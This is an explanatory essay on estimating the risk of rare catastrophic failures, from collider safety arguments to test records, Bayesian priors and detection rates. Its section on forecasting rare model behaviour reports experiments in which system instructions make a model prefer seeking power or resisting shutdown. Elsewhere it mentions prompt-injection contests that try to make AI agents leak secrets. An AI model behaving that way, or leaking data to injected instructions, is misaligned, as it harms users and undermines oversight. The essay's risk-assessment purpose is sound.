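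Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter too. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. From this they calculated a risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The calculation needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

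The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to its inhabitants even if such disasters were common. Correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Experts had missed a significant gap in an important safety argument, as one might fear from the formula. But the conclusion still held after the correction, with an even lower limit on the risk, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the activity is dangerous.

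The chance of disaster if the argument fails is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues used an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. If the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit, and they thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it. A physicist could reply that assuming a higher one is just as bold. The formula shows that a report can't by itself justify a figure like one in a billion, but it doesn't show what the right figure is. This applies especially to the probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the main study of black holes at the collider, mentioned in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects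 that such a number leaves open how likely the estimate is to be wrong.

Adding independent arguments helps more than making one estimate more precise. Mangano's study first argues that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced the dangerous kind. If they could shed it, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and no single mistake in physics could undermine more than one of them, the chance that all three fail is one in a million.

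The same formula applies to arguments for danger. Suppose an argument, if sound, makes a disaster 95% likely. A reader thinks it is 60% likely to be sound and would otherwise put the risk at 5%. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 59%. Allowing for error lowers this estimate, whereas it raised the collider estimate. An estimate of 10% would hardly change if the chance of a flaw were small. The 5% has to come from outside the argument, for example from a base rate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no one has a usable base rate for extinction caused by AI.

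A critic might object that this reasoning would also count against dropping a pencil, because nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel. They also apply the formula to their own method, and conclude that even a reader who is 90% sure the method is wrong should raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

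### A proof with a missing premise

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. Computers can now check the calculation in some safety arguments almost perfectly, which leaves mainly errors of theory and modelling to look for. One example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose code of about 8,700 lines keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2013 a team published a computer-checked proof that seL4 also stops secrets from passing between programs against the owner's policy. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the proof's length as about 200,000 lines.

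Four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a flaw in the processors that run such software. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. When the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work slightly changes how long later operations take. An attacker who measures those times can work out secret data.

The safety argument that people wanted to draw from the proof goes like this:

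1. Secrets can't pass between programs through any channel in the model, except where the policy allows it.
2. The model contains every channel through which secrets can pass.
3. So secrets can't pass between programs except where the policy allows it.

Only the first premise had a proof. Spectre exploited a channel that the proof's hardware model leaves out, so it didn't refute the proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the model doesn't capture every channel, and that the proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing. A later paper, *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), tries to close this gap by building on the original proof.

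Böhme calls the missing timing requirement an unknown unknown. That seems too lenient on anyone who relied on the proof, because seL4's developers had excluded timing in writing. The developers didn't foresee Spectre, but a careful reader of their assumptions could have graded the claim that timing leaks no information as merely conceivable. A reader who remembered only that seL4 was "proved secure" couldn't have done so, because that summary omits the assumptions.

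The computer scientists Herley and van Oorschot explain in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* why more proof can't solve this problem. Deduction only draws out what is already in the premises, so only observation can show how well a model fits a real machine. Böhme agrees but thinks people can keep narrowing the gap between the two. Whenever an attack succeeds despite a proof, engineers should repair both the software and the method that missed the flaw, then look for the next attack. Confidence in the second premise then depends on how hard people have looked for a missing channel since the last repair without finding one, which is a kind of clean record.

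### Why precautions accumulate

One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no amount of use without a successful attack shows that it is secure, because one may still come. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can therefore show that a precaution is insufficient, but never that it is unnecessary.

To refute the claim that a password must have more than six characters to be secure, someone would have to find a shorter password that is secure, and nobody can observe that a password is secure. Herley used six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without any trouble, but a defender of the rule can always say that nobody has broken into the account yet. Changing the claim from "a bad outcome will happen" to "a bad outcome can happen" doesn't help, because a bad outcome can happen without any precaution that prevents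 something.

One counterexample can refute the claim that a precaution is sufficient. Anthropic's rule about which web addresses its assistant could open was supposed to stop leaks, and Paul's alphabet of links showed that it didn't. New attacks can therefore add to the list of recommended precautions, but no observation can remove one. The list may eventually become impossible to follow. Someone with 100 accounts who gives each one a random password of ordinary strength has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Experts can't say which rules to drop either. In one survey, 231 experts disagreed widely about how important each piece of advice was.

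People can test many of the premises of a worst-case argument, as Anthropic's contractor did with its 720 attempts, even though no period without leaks can refute the conclusion that an agent can leak. This limit weakens the argument most when someone goes straight from "it can leak" to "so you must do this".

Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. Willison holds that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding having all three abilities in one agent. A year without incident could not refute that claim. But a company could give skilled attackers two copies of the same agent for a month, block one copy from sending anything out, and predict that the unrestricted copy will leak more. If neither leaks, the restriction made no difference under those conditions. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits the outgoing network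 requests that ChatGPT can make, would suit such a test because OpenAI says exactly what it should prevent. Injected instructions may still distort ChatGPT's answers, but the mode should make it harder for attackers to get data out.

A deadline also makes a claim testable, because a prediction that something will happen "sooner or later" can never be proved wrong. Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a security disaster for coding agents on the scale of the Challenger space shuttle accident. That prediction would be wrong if the year ended without one.

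Herley sets out the limits of this remedy. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same voyage until a ship sinks, so equal outcomes don't prove that lifeboats are useless. Attackers may ignore a weakness only because they have an easier way in, and start exploiting the weakness once someone closes the easier way. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, showing that a precaution works would take millions of users and several years. For the most serious failures, then, the test that would justify a precaution is often impractical. In those cases, it matters a great deal whether the precaution is a burden once, like replacing a piece of software, or every day, like a rule about passwords.

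### Turning scenarios into estimates

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires them to model severe risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define these methods. Several groups have proposed some. Most start with a written scenario and then quantify it, much as nuclear engineers have done since the 1970s.

Analysts using Murray and colleagues' method first list the possible attackers, targets and kinds of attack. For cybercrime this gives 560 combinations, and the analysts choose a representative few. For each one, they calculate the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected damage is $10 million a year.

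The analysts make this estimate for a world without AI, then ask experts how each number would change if criminals had a model that could solve, say, a certain coding problem but nothing harder. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the expected damage would be $30 million. The experts give a low, a high and a most likely value for each number, and a computer draws at random from these ranges many times to show how uncertain the total is. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to several kinds of cyberattack.

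As a check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities that they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review. He objected to all three, which suggests he read the figures carefully. The other nine could still be wrong, since a reviewer can spot a figure that departs from professional opinion but not an error that the whole profession shares.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry more about scenarios that nobody has thought of. They want one team to write detailed stories of disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. They modelled this on a US government exercise in which insurers estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The exercise specifies the date and time, the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind.

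Such detail makes the damage much easier to estimate, because an insurer can look up which buildings it covers downwind. It doesn't help with the probability, because every added detail makes the scenario less likely, and the chance of a bomb on that corner on that Tuesday is practically zero. The underwriters need the chance of any similar event, so they have to decide what counts as similar, which is again the problem of choosing a reference class. The American exercise avoids this problem because it covers only losses.

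Coarser numbers may suit the evidence better. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* describes how oil refineries use them. The essay was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Refinery engineers look for the worst credible scenario, so they consider an exploding reactor but not a meteor strike. They put its likelihood over one year into a broad band, such as between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and estimate it again after allowing for planned precautions. But refineries have decades of failure data to guide the choice of band. For a new kind of AI system, experts may disagree by several bands, and the method can't resolve their disagreement.

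Jackson and colleagues compare the scenario method with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A network can represent links between steps that simple multiplication ignores. But it needs a table of probabilities for every event, and these tables can grow exponentially as the network gets more complex. Experts would have to estimate most of the probabilities by judgement, so the extra detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

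Neither method has passed the usual test of comparing predictions with what happened, as insurers do with flood models, because the catastrophes in question haven't occurred. Until they do, analysts can check whether a model's results change greatly when they change a doubtful input, and whether models built on different assumptions rank the same precautions highest. Agreement on the ranking can be useful even when the models' total risk estimates differ. These totals will often be too low because they include only the scenarios someone has thought of. A developer could reasonably use such a total to choose between two defences, but not to show that its system is below a legal limit on risk.

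## How low a failure rate a clean record can show

Unlike a risk model built from scenarios, a clean record is also evidence about failures nobody thought of, because a failure from any cause would have ended it. A longer record makes a high failure rate less plausible, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the result of one use has no bearing on the next. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, so n uses in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

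(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. For a sample of ten, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

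Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss an example from radiology in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists give patients a contrast agent to make organs show up on a scan. One agent is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The upper limit on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. An agent exactly as risky as the old one would have a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients, so the new agent's record is hardly evidence of an improvement. Showing with 95% confidence that it is no worse than the old one would take 2,000 patients without a reaction.

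The limit means that if the true failure rate were above 1.8%, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1.8%. Saying how probable a particular rate is requires a prior, as in the leaky cellar example.

### What counts as one trial

The agent Fiu received 6,000 emails in the hackmyclaw contest, so the rule gives a limit of 3/6,000, or one leak in 2,000 emails. But those emails came from about 2,000 people. If each person counts as one trial, the limit is 3/2,000, or one successful sender in 667.

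The two limits agree for a future group that behaves like the first one. If another 2,000 people send another 6,000 emails, the expected number of leaks is at most three under either limit. The limits differ when the average number of emails per sender changes. If 300 strangers send the agent one email each, the expected number is at most 0.15 under the per-email limit and 0.45 under the per-sender limit.

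The higher figure is safer here, because counting by email treats each person's repeat attempts as new evidence about strangers. If the contestant who sent twenty variations started from a bad idea, the last nineteen were likely to fail once the first had, and they revealed little about whether the next stranger would have a better idea. Most people wrote only once, so a minority sent most of the emails.

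Even 2,000 may be too high a count if contestants had the same ideas. If they tried only 100 different tricks between them (an invented number), the limit per trick would be 3%. Anyone judging the risk should therefore group the attempts that would probably have succeeded or failed together, and count each group once. For example, the 720 clean attempts on Anthropic's coding agent came from 72 scenarios, so the limit is one in 240 per attempt but one in 24 per scenario.

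### From an upper limit to a best estimate

An upper limit is the highest failure rate still consistent with the record, and it is usually much higher than the rate to expect. The observed rate of zero is also a poor forecast, because 6,000 emails without a leak don't show that a leak is impossible.

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after n trials without a failure the next trial fails with probability 1/(n + 2). This is the failure rate you get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For Fiu, it is one in 6,002.

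The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 and close to 1. Using it amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the record, so the estimate is 0.5/6,001, or about one in 12,000. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, yet one estimate is about twice the other. If 60 of the 6,000 emails had caused a leak, the two methods would have given 1.02% and 1.01%, and the choice between them would hardly have mattered. With no leaks, the added failure is the only failure in the calculation, so halving it roughly halves the estimate.

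Winkler and colleagues point out that anyone can bring the estimate as close to zero as they like by shrinking the imaginary failure. They also object that both priors give even odds that the failure rate is above 50%. No radiologist would believe that about a contrast agent, and nobody would connect an email assistant to a file of passwords if they thought most hostile emails would extract them.

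### When caution backfires

James Smith, one of the three statisticians, had a personal reason to doubt that a judge who is unsure which estimate to use should simply take the highest. His newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000, and the test detected 99.9% of cases. To work out how likely it was that Casey had the disorder, her parents also needed the rate of false positives, but their only evidence for it was the earlier run of tests without one.

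The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/13,000 for the false positive rate. Putting that into Bayes' rule gives a little under a 2% chance that Casey had the disorder. Although the upper limit seems cautious, it makes illness look less likely, because a higher false positive rate makes a positive result more likely to be a false alarm. With medical experts' help, Smith and his colleagues chose a prior equivalent to one false positive in 1,000 earlier tests. Adding the 13,000 negatives gave an expected rate of one in 14,000, and a 5.3% chance that Casey was ill. Using the observed rate of zero would have made her illness certain.

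The owner of an AI agent could make the same mistake with a filter that flags suspicious emails. If the filter has handled 13,000 emails without a false alarm, an owner who cautiously assumes a high false-alarm rate will be too ready to ignore the first real alarm.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that a judge should be candid instead of conservative, which means starting from everything known and keeping the whole range of uncertainty until it is clear which part matters to the decision. They suppose that a radiologist expects the new contrast agent to have the old agent's rate of 0.15% and is 95% sure that the new rate is below 0.75%. They fit a standard curve to these two judgements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected rate falls to 0.022%, and the radiologist is 95% sure that it is below 0.11%. A hospital that used the rule of three's 1.8% as the new agent's rate would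 keep the old agent, even though on this analysis the new one is probably safer.

The objection to ignorant priors is convincing, but this replacement infers a lot from only 167 patients. It lowers the expected rate sevenfold, even though an agent as risky as the old one would probably have had the same record. The fall comes mostly from the shape of the curve. A curve of that type that fits both judgements also gives better than even odds that the reaction happens to fewer than one patient in a hundred million, which the radiologist never said and probably doesn't believe.

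### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reliability engineers can avoid such accidental beliefs by using conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, then reports the least favourable result given by any prior that fits those beliefs.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the rule of three to self-driving cars. The American fatality rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company's cars would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The think tank RAND had already published the same mileage figure.

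An assessor using the conservative method sets an engineering goal, here a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, and states how confident they are, before any road tests, that the car meets it. They also set a lower limit on the failure rate, because even a perfect driving program can't prevent a burst tyre. This limit makes no difference as long as nobody dies in the tests.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal but hasn't said how dangerous it would be if it misses. The method then uses the least favourable possibility. A car far more dangerous than a human driver would probably have killed someone early in the tests. A car only just worse than a human is the hardest to rule out, so the method assigns the whole remaining 10% to that case.

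Bayes' rule then gives the number of miles needed. The odds that the car is too dangerous start at 1 to 9 and have to fall to 1 to 19, so the likelihood ratio has to fall to 9/19, or about 0.47. That takes 69 million miles without a death. A car just worse than a human driver would drive that far without one 47% of the time, and a car that meets the goal would do so 99% of the time. An assessor who started with only 10% confidence would need a likelihood ratio of 1/171, which takes 476 million miles.

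A strong prior therefore saves the company more than 200 million miles of driving, but somebody has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop could provide the justification, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods even if they can't verify the neural network that does the driving. This argument from mechanism needs the same premise-by-premise testing as an argument for danger. The method also keeps an assessor from claiming that the car is better than the engineering goal, however many miles it drives without a death, because the assessor never stated any belief about rates below that goal.

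The same paper deals with software updates. If the old version has driven its 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed when it started from nothing. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict goal, but for the new version has only a comparison with the old one, and doubts it. AI companies replace their models every few months, so few of them can simply carry an old clean record over to a new product.

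Caution of this kind requires many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many tests a program must pass before it has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 requests correctly. Under Laplace's prior, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst within each range. The answer rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they set the boundaries between ranges. About nine-tenths of those tests make up for the discarded detail, which Laplace's prior had assumed without evidence.

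### When tests pass or fail together

The calculations so far assume that the result of one test does not affect the next. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems to shut the reactor down in an emergency. The target for the backup system was at most one failure in 10,000 emergencies. By the rule for 99% confidence, showing this takes about 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure.

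*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, so that successes cluster and failures cluster. As the system passes more tests, the assessor's confidence that it meets the target at first rises, much as it would without this doubt, but then peaks and falls towards zero. By then, an assessor who had assumed independence would be almost certain that the system was safe. If the results were perfectly correlated, a system that misses the target could still pass every test with a probability of up to 0.9999, however many tests were run.

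A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why confidence falls. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities:

- 75%: the system fails once in 100,000 demands, comfortably within the target.
- 20%: it fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands, and the tests are independent.
- 5%: it is just as bad, but the tests are all too easy to reveal it.

After 35,000 tests without a failure, the second possibility has almost been ruled out, and confidence in the system has risen from 75% to 90%. But even the good system should fail about three times in 300,000 tests, so a clean record of that length is suspicious, and confidence falls to 43%. After a million clean tests it is below 0.1%, because the good system should have failed about ten times by then, and easy tests are far more likely to produce such a record.

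This fall in confidence can be avoided if the software is simple enough to be entirely free of faults, since a faultless program would pass even a million tests. If the 75% in this example stood for "no faults at all", confidence would rise to about 94% and stay there. Further tests of the same kind would not help to tell whether the program was perfect or the tests were easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this can apply to nuclear protection software, but does not extend it to self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning that nobody expects to be perfect. Nobody expects an AI agent to be perfect either. The paper also shows that an assessor can sometimes be more confident after a few failures than after none, because isolated failures are evidence that the tests can detect faults.

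A long clean record isn't normally bad news. The conservative method assumes the worst kind of correlation that the assessor has not ruled out. Someone who checks the tests and finds them realistic can lower the 5%, but that takes evidence about the tests themselves, which more passes won't provide.

### Failure rates too low to test for

Some safety requirements are so strict that testing can't show whether a system meets them, even if every test is perfect. Two papers published in 1993 made this case for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. A single copy would have to run continuously for about 1.14 million years to produce one failure, and 10,000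 copies would still need 114 years. By the rule of three, a clean record would need 3 billion flights, which would take three times as long. Butler and Finelli added that such systems cost so much that more than ten copies can rarely be tested.

They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

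Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer starts with no useful beliefs about a program and watches it run for some time without failing, the odds are even that it will run for as long again. Even odds of another billion hours therefore require a billion hours of observation without a failure. To conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the typical time to failure is a million hours, an observer must almost believe it before the test begins.

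The strict requirements are understandable. Regulators often require critical systems on airliners to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a system that only just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems.

Experiments had found that building several versions of a program and letting them vote helped, but much less than it would have if the versions failed independently. Two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 times would fail together only once in 100 million. Littlewood and Strigini argue that separate teams' programs do not fail independently, because some inputs are hard for everybody. If one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too.

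In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on the failure rate that testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Computers had become much faster since 1993, so engineers could simulate far more operation, and the main doubt was shifting from the number of tests to whether the test equipment could be trusted.

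The same is true of AI agents. A company can run thousands of test sessions at once, and a large laboratory could run three million. If none failed, that would be enough for an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. It is much harder to make those sessions as varied as what customers and attackers will do.

### Small rates in large deployments

Suppose an agent fails in one session out of 100,000. A customer who uses it 100 times a year has a one in 1,000 chance of seeing a failure that year and may reasonably ignore that risk. The company that runs ten million sessions should expect 100 failures, because the expected number is the failure rate multiplied by the number of sessions.

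A pre-release test of 1,000 sessions would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong with this agent. Even a much longer clean record is consistent with many failures at this scale. If Fiu's owner expected ten million hostile emails like those in the contest, the upper limit of one in 2,000 would mean up to 5,000 leaks. Laplace's estimate would give about 1,670 and Jeffreys's about 830.

For the most serious failures, a company may want to promise that not even one will happen. A deployment of ten million sessions has a 95% chance of no failures only if the failure rate is below about one in 195 million. Showing this by testing alone, again with 95% confidence, would take 585 million clean sessions, almost sixty times as many as in the deployment. This ratio is the same for a deployment of any size.

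### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

Ordinary tests record only whether the model refused a prompt, which discards information that could reduce the number of tests needed. Because a model's wording varies randomly, one refused prompt might get a harmful response once in a thousand attempts and another once in a trillion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for each prompt and use the highest values to predict what will happen with many more prompts.

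The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements. It describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow as the sample gets larger. Jones and colleagues take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and transform each probability p into −log(−log p). They fit a straight line relating these values to the logarithm of the number of prompts, then extend the line.

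Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the most dangerous has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the tenth most dangerous has a one in 100 million chance. The tenth worst of 1,000 is roughly as dangerous as the worst a tester would expect among 100. So going from 100 prompts to 1,000 raises the worst probability from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which halves the exponent. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent halves again with every further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then produce the harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. Yet all 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have passed an ordinary test, and from that result a tester using the rule of three could have concluded only that the average failure rate was probably below one in 333.

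To check the method, the team had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of prompts and compared them with results from much larger samples. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a revealing keyword in it, because a computer can do that in a single step. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst prompt's probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

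Across all the sample sizes and the four models in the main experiment, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these misses were for very small probabilities, where two chances can differ by a factor of 1,000 and both still be remote. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores and so gave no special weight to the worst ones, was too low in 72%.

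Predicting one exact sentence is easier to check than predicting whether a model will give useful instructions in any wording. To test the second, more realistic kind of prediction, Jones and colleagues had to sample at least 100 answers to every prompt, so they used one model and 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

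They also tested behaviour that no attacker is trying to cause. A company that builds on a language model gives it standing instructions, for instance to act as a sales or medical assistant, and some instructions might make it more inclined to seek power or resist being switched off. The team generated 100,000 sets of instructions and measured how often the model chose the bad option in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small sample had made the model prefer the bad option. There, errors averaged 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. A model that picks the safe option on a questionnaire may also behave differently when it has real tools.

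Irarrázaval could apply the same idea to the hackmyclaw emails by running each one through the model several hundred times. If a few emails made the model leak the secret once in a hundred runs, Fiu would have been lucky in the contest. If none ever did, Irarrázaval would have better evidence than the original count of 6,000, at least about emails like those.

The method still depends on the future resembling the test. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not change their prompts in response to the model. Each forecast also rests on only ten prompts, so an unusual sample can change the slope of the line. Their largest checks covered a thousandfold increase at most, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They argue correctly that this requires only slightly more extrapolation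 on a logarithmic graph, but they did not test whether the line stays straight over that distance. They suggest that companies keep measuring the highest failure probabilities after release, so that engineers can correct the forecast as real prompts come in and act before the worst prompt causes a failure.

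## Whether failures would have been noticed and reported

When we apply the rule of three, we count every use without a reported failure as a success. That was close to accurate in the hackmyclaw contest, because anyone who got the secret out of Fiu could claim a prize. But a thief who got passwords out of a company's email assistant would want to hide it, and the company might not find out for months, if ever, because it would still have its own copy of the passwords. A record of 6,000 hostile emails with no reported leak would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety for that company than it is for Irarrázaval.

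A lack of reported failures is evidence of safety only to the degree that a dangerous system would have produced reports by now. That depends partly on the detection probability, which is the chance that somebody would notice a failure and report it where the person judging the risk can see the report.

### Absence of evidence

The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used the familiar saying "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as the title of a short article in the British Medical Journal in 1995. They warned doctors about clinical trials that find no statistically significant difference between two treatments. People call such trials "negative" and conclude that the treatments work equally well, but many of the trials were too small to detect a difference that matters. In one of their examples, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack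 found a significant benefit, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut deaths by about 22%.

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober tested the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" against the rules of probability. If finding a fossil midway between two species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then searching and not finding one must be some evidence that they don't. The chances of finding it and not finding it add up to one, so a hypothesis that raises the first lowers the second. But the evidence can be very weak, because few animals leave fossils. If searchers would have a 1% chance of finding one given a shared ancestor, and no chance otherwise, then not finding one has a likelihood ratio of 0.99.

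Yudkowsky had argued the same in a 2007 essay whose title turns the slogan round, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional committee that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested that they were saving themselves for a coordinated attack. If sabotage would have increased Warren's suspicion, then its absence should have reduced it, at least a little. (A test record can be suspiciously clean, but only when a good system would also have failed a few times by then.)

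The slogan is therefore false, strictly speaking, but it is good advice for anyone whose search would probably have missed what they were looking for. Natural gas has no smell, so gas companies add a chemical that people can smell long before the gas is concentrated enough to explode. If a kitchen doesn't smell of gas, it very probably has no serious leak. Carbon monoxide has no smell either, but nobody adds one, so a kitchen that smells normal could still contain a lethal amount of it.

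### The chance of hearing nothing

Let λ be the number of failures that a dangerous system would have had by now, on average, and let d be the detection probability. The expected number of reports is then λ × d. If the failures happen independently and each has its own separate chance of coming to light, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events, and

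P(no reports | dangerous) = e^(−λd)

Suppose a dangerous system would have failed 20 times on average by now. If half of all failures are reported, such a system would produce ten reports on average, and the chance of none would be e^(−10), or about 0.00005. If only one failure in a hundred is reported, it would produce 0.2 reports on average, and the chance of none would be e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

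A safe system produces no reports, so these probabilities of hearing nothing from a dangerous system are also the likelihood ratios. Someone who starts at even odds and hears nothing should put the chance that the system is dangerous at about one in 22,000 in the first case and 45% (odds of 0.82 to 1) in the second. False alarms don't change these results if they are equally common with safe and dangerous systems, because they make silence less likely for both by the same factor.

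The chance of seeing no reports falls from 50% to 5% when the expected number of reports rises to about three, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit of 3/(n × d) on the failure rate after n uses without a report, where d is the probability of detecting a failure. With 6,000 hostile emails and a detection probability of 1%, the company's limit is one leak in 20 emails, compared with one in 2,000 for the contest.

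Failures are often detected together or not at all, and then the formula makes a lack of reports look more reassuring than it is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's monitoring works and catches every failure, and a 50% chance that it is broken and catches none. Each failure still has a detection probability of 0.5, but the chance of no reports after 20 failures is now also about 50%. A judge who started at even odds between 20 failures and none should therefore end at a 33% probability that the failures happened.

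### From a failure to a report

An outside judge will hear about a failure only if someone notices it, traces it to the agent, discloses it, and records it where people who count incidents will look. If each step has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the judge has a one in 16 chance of hearing about any given failure. Twenty failures would then produce 1.25 reports on average. A judge who thought twenty failures and none were equally likely, and then heard nothing, would lower the probability of twenty failures from 50% to 22%. In several incidents in 2026, one of these steps failed.

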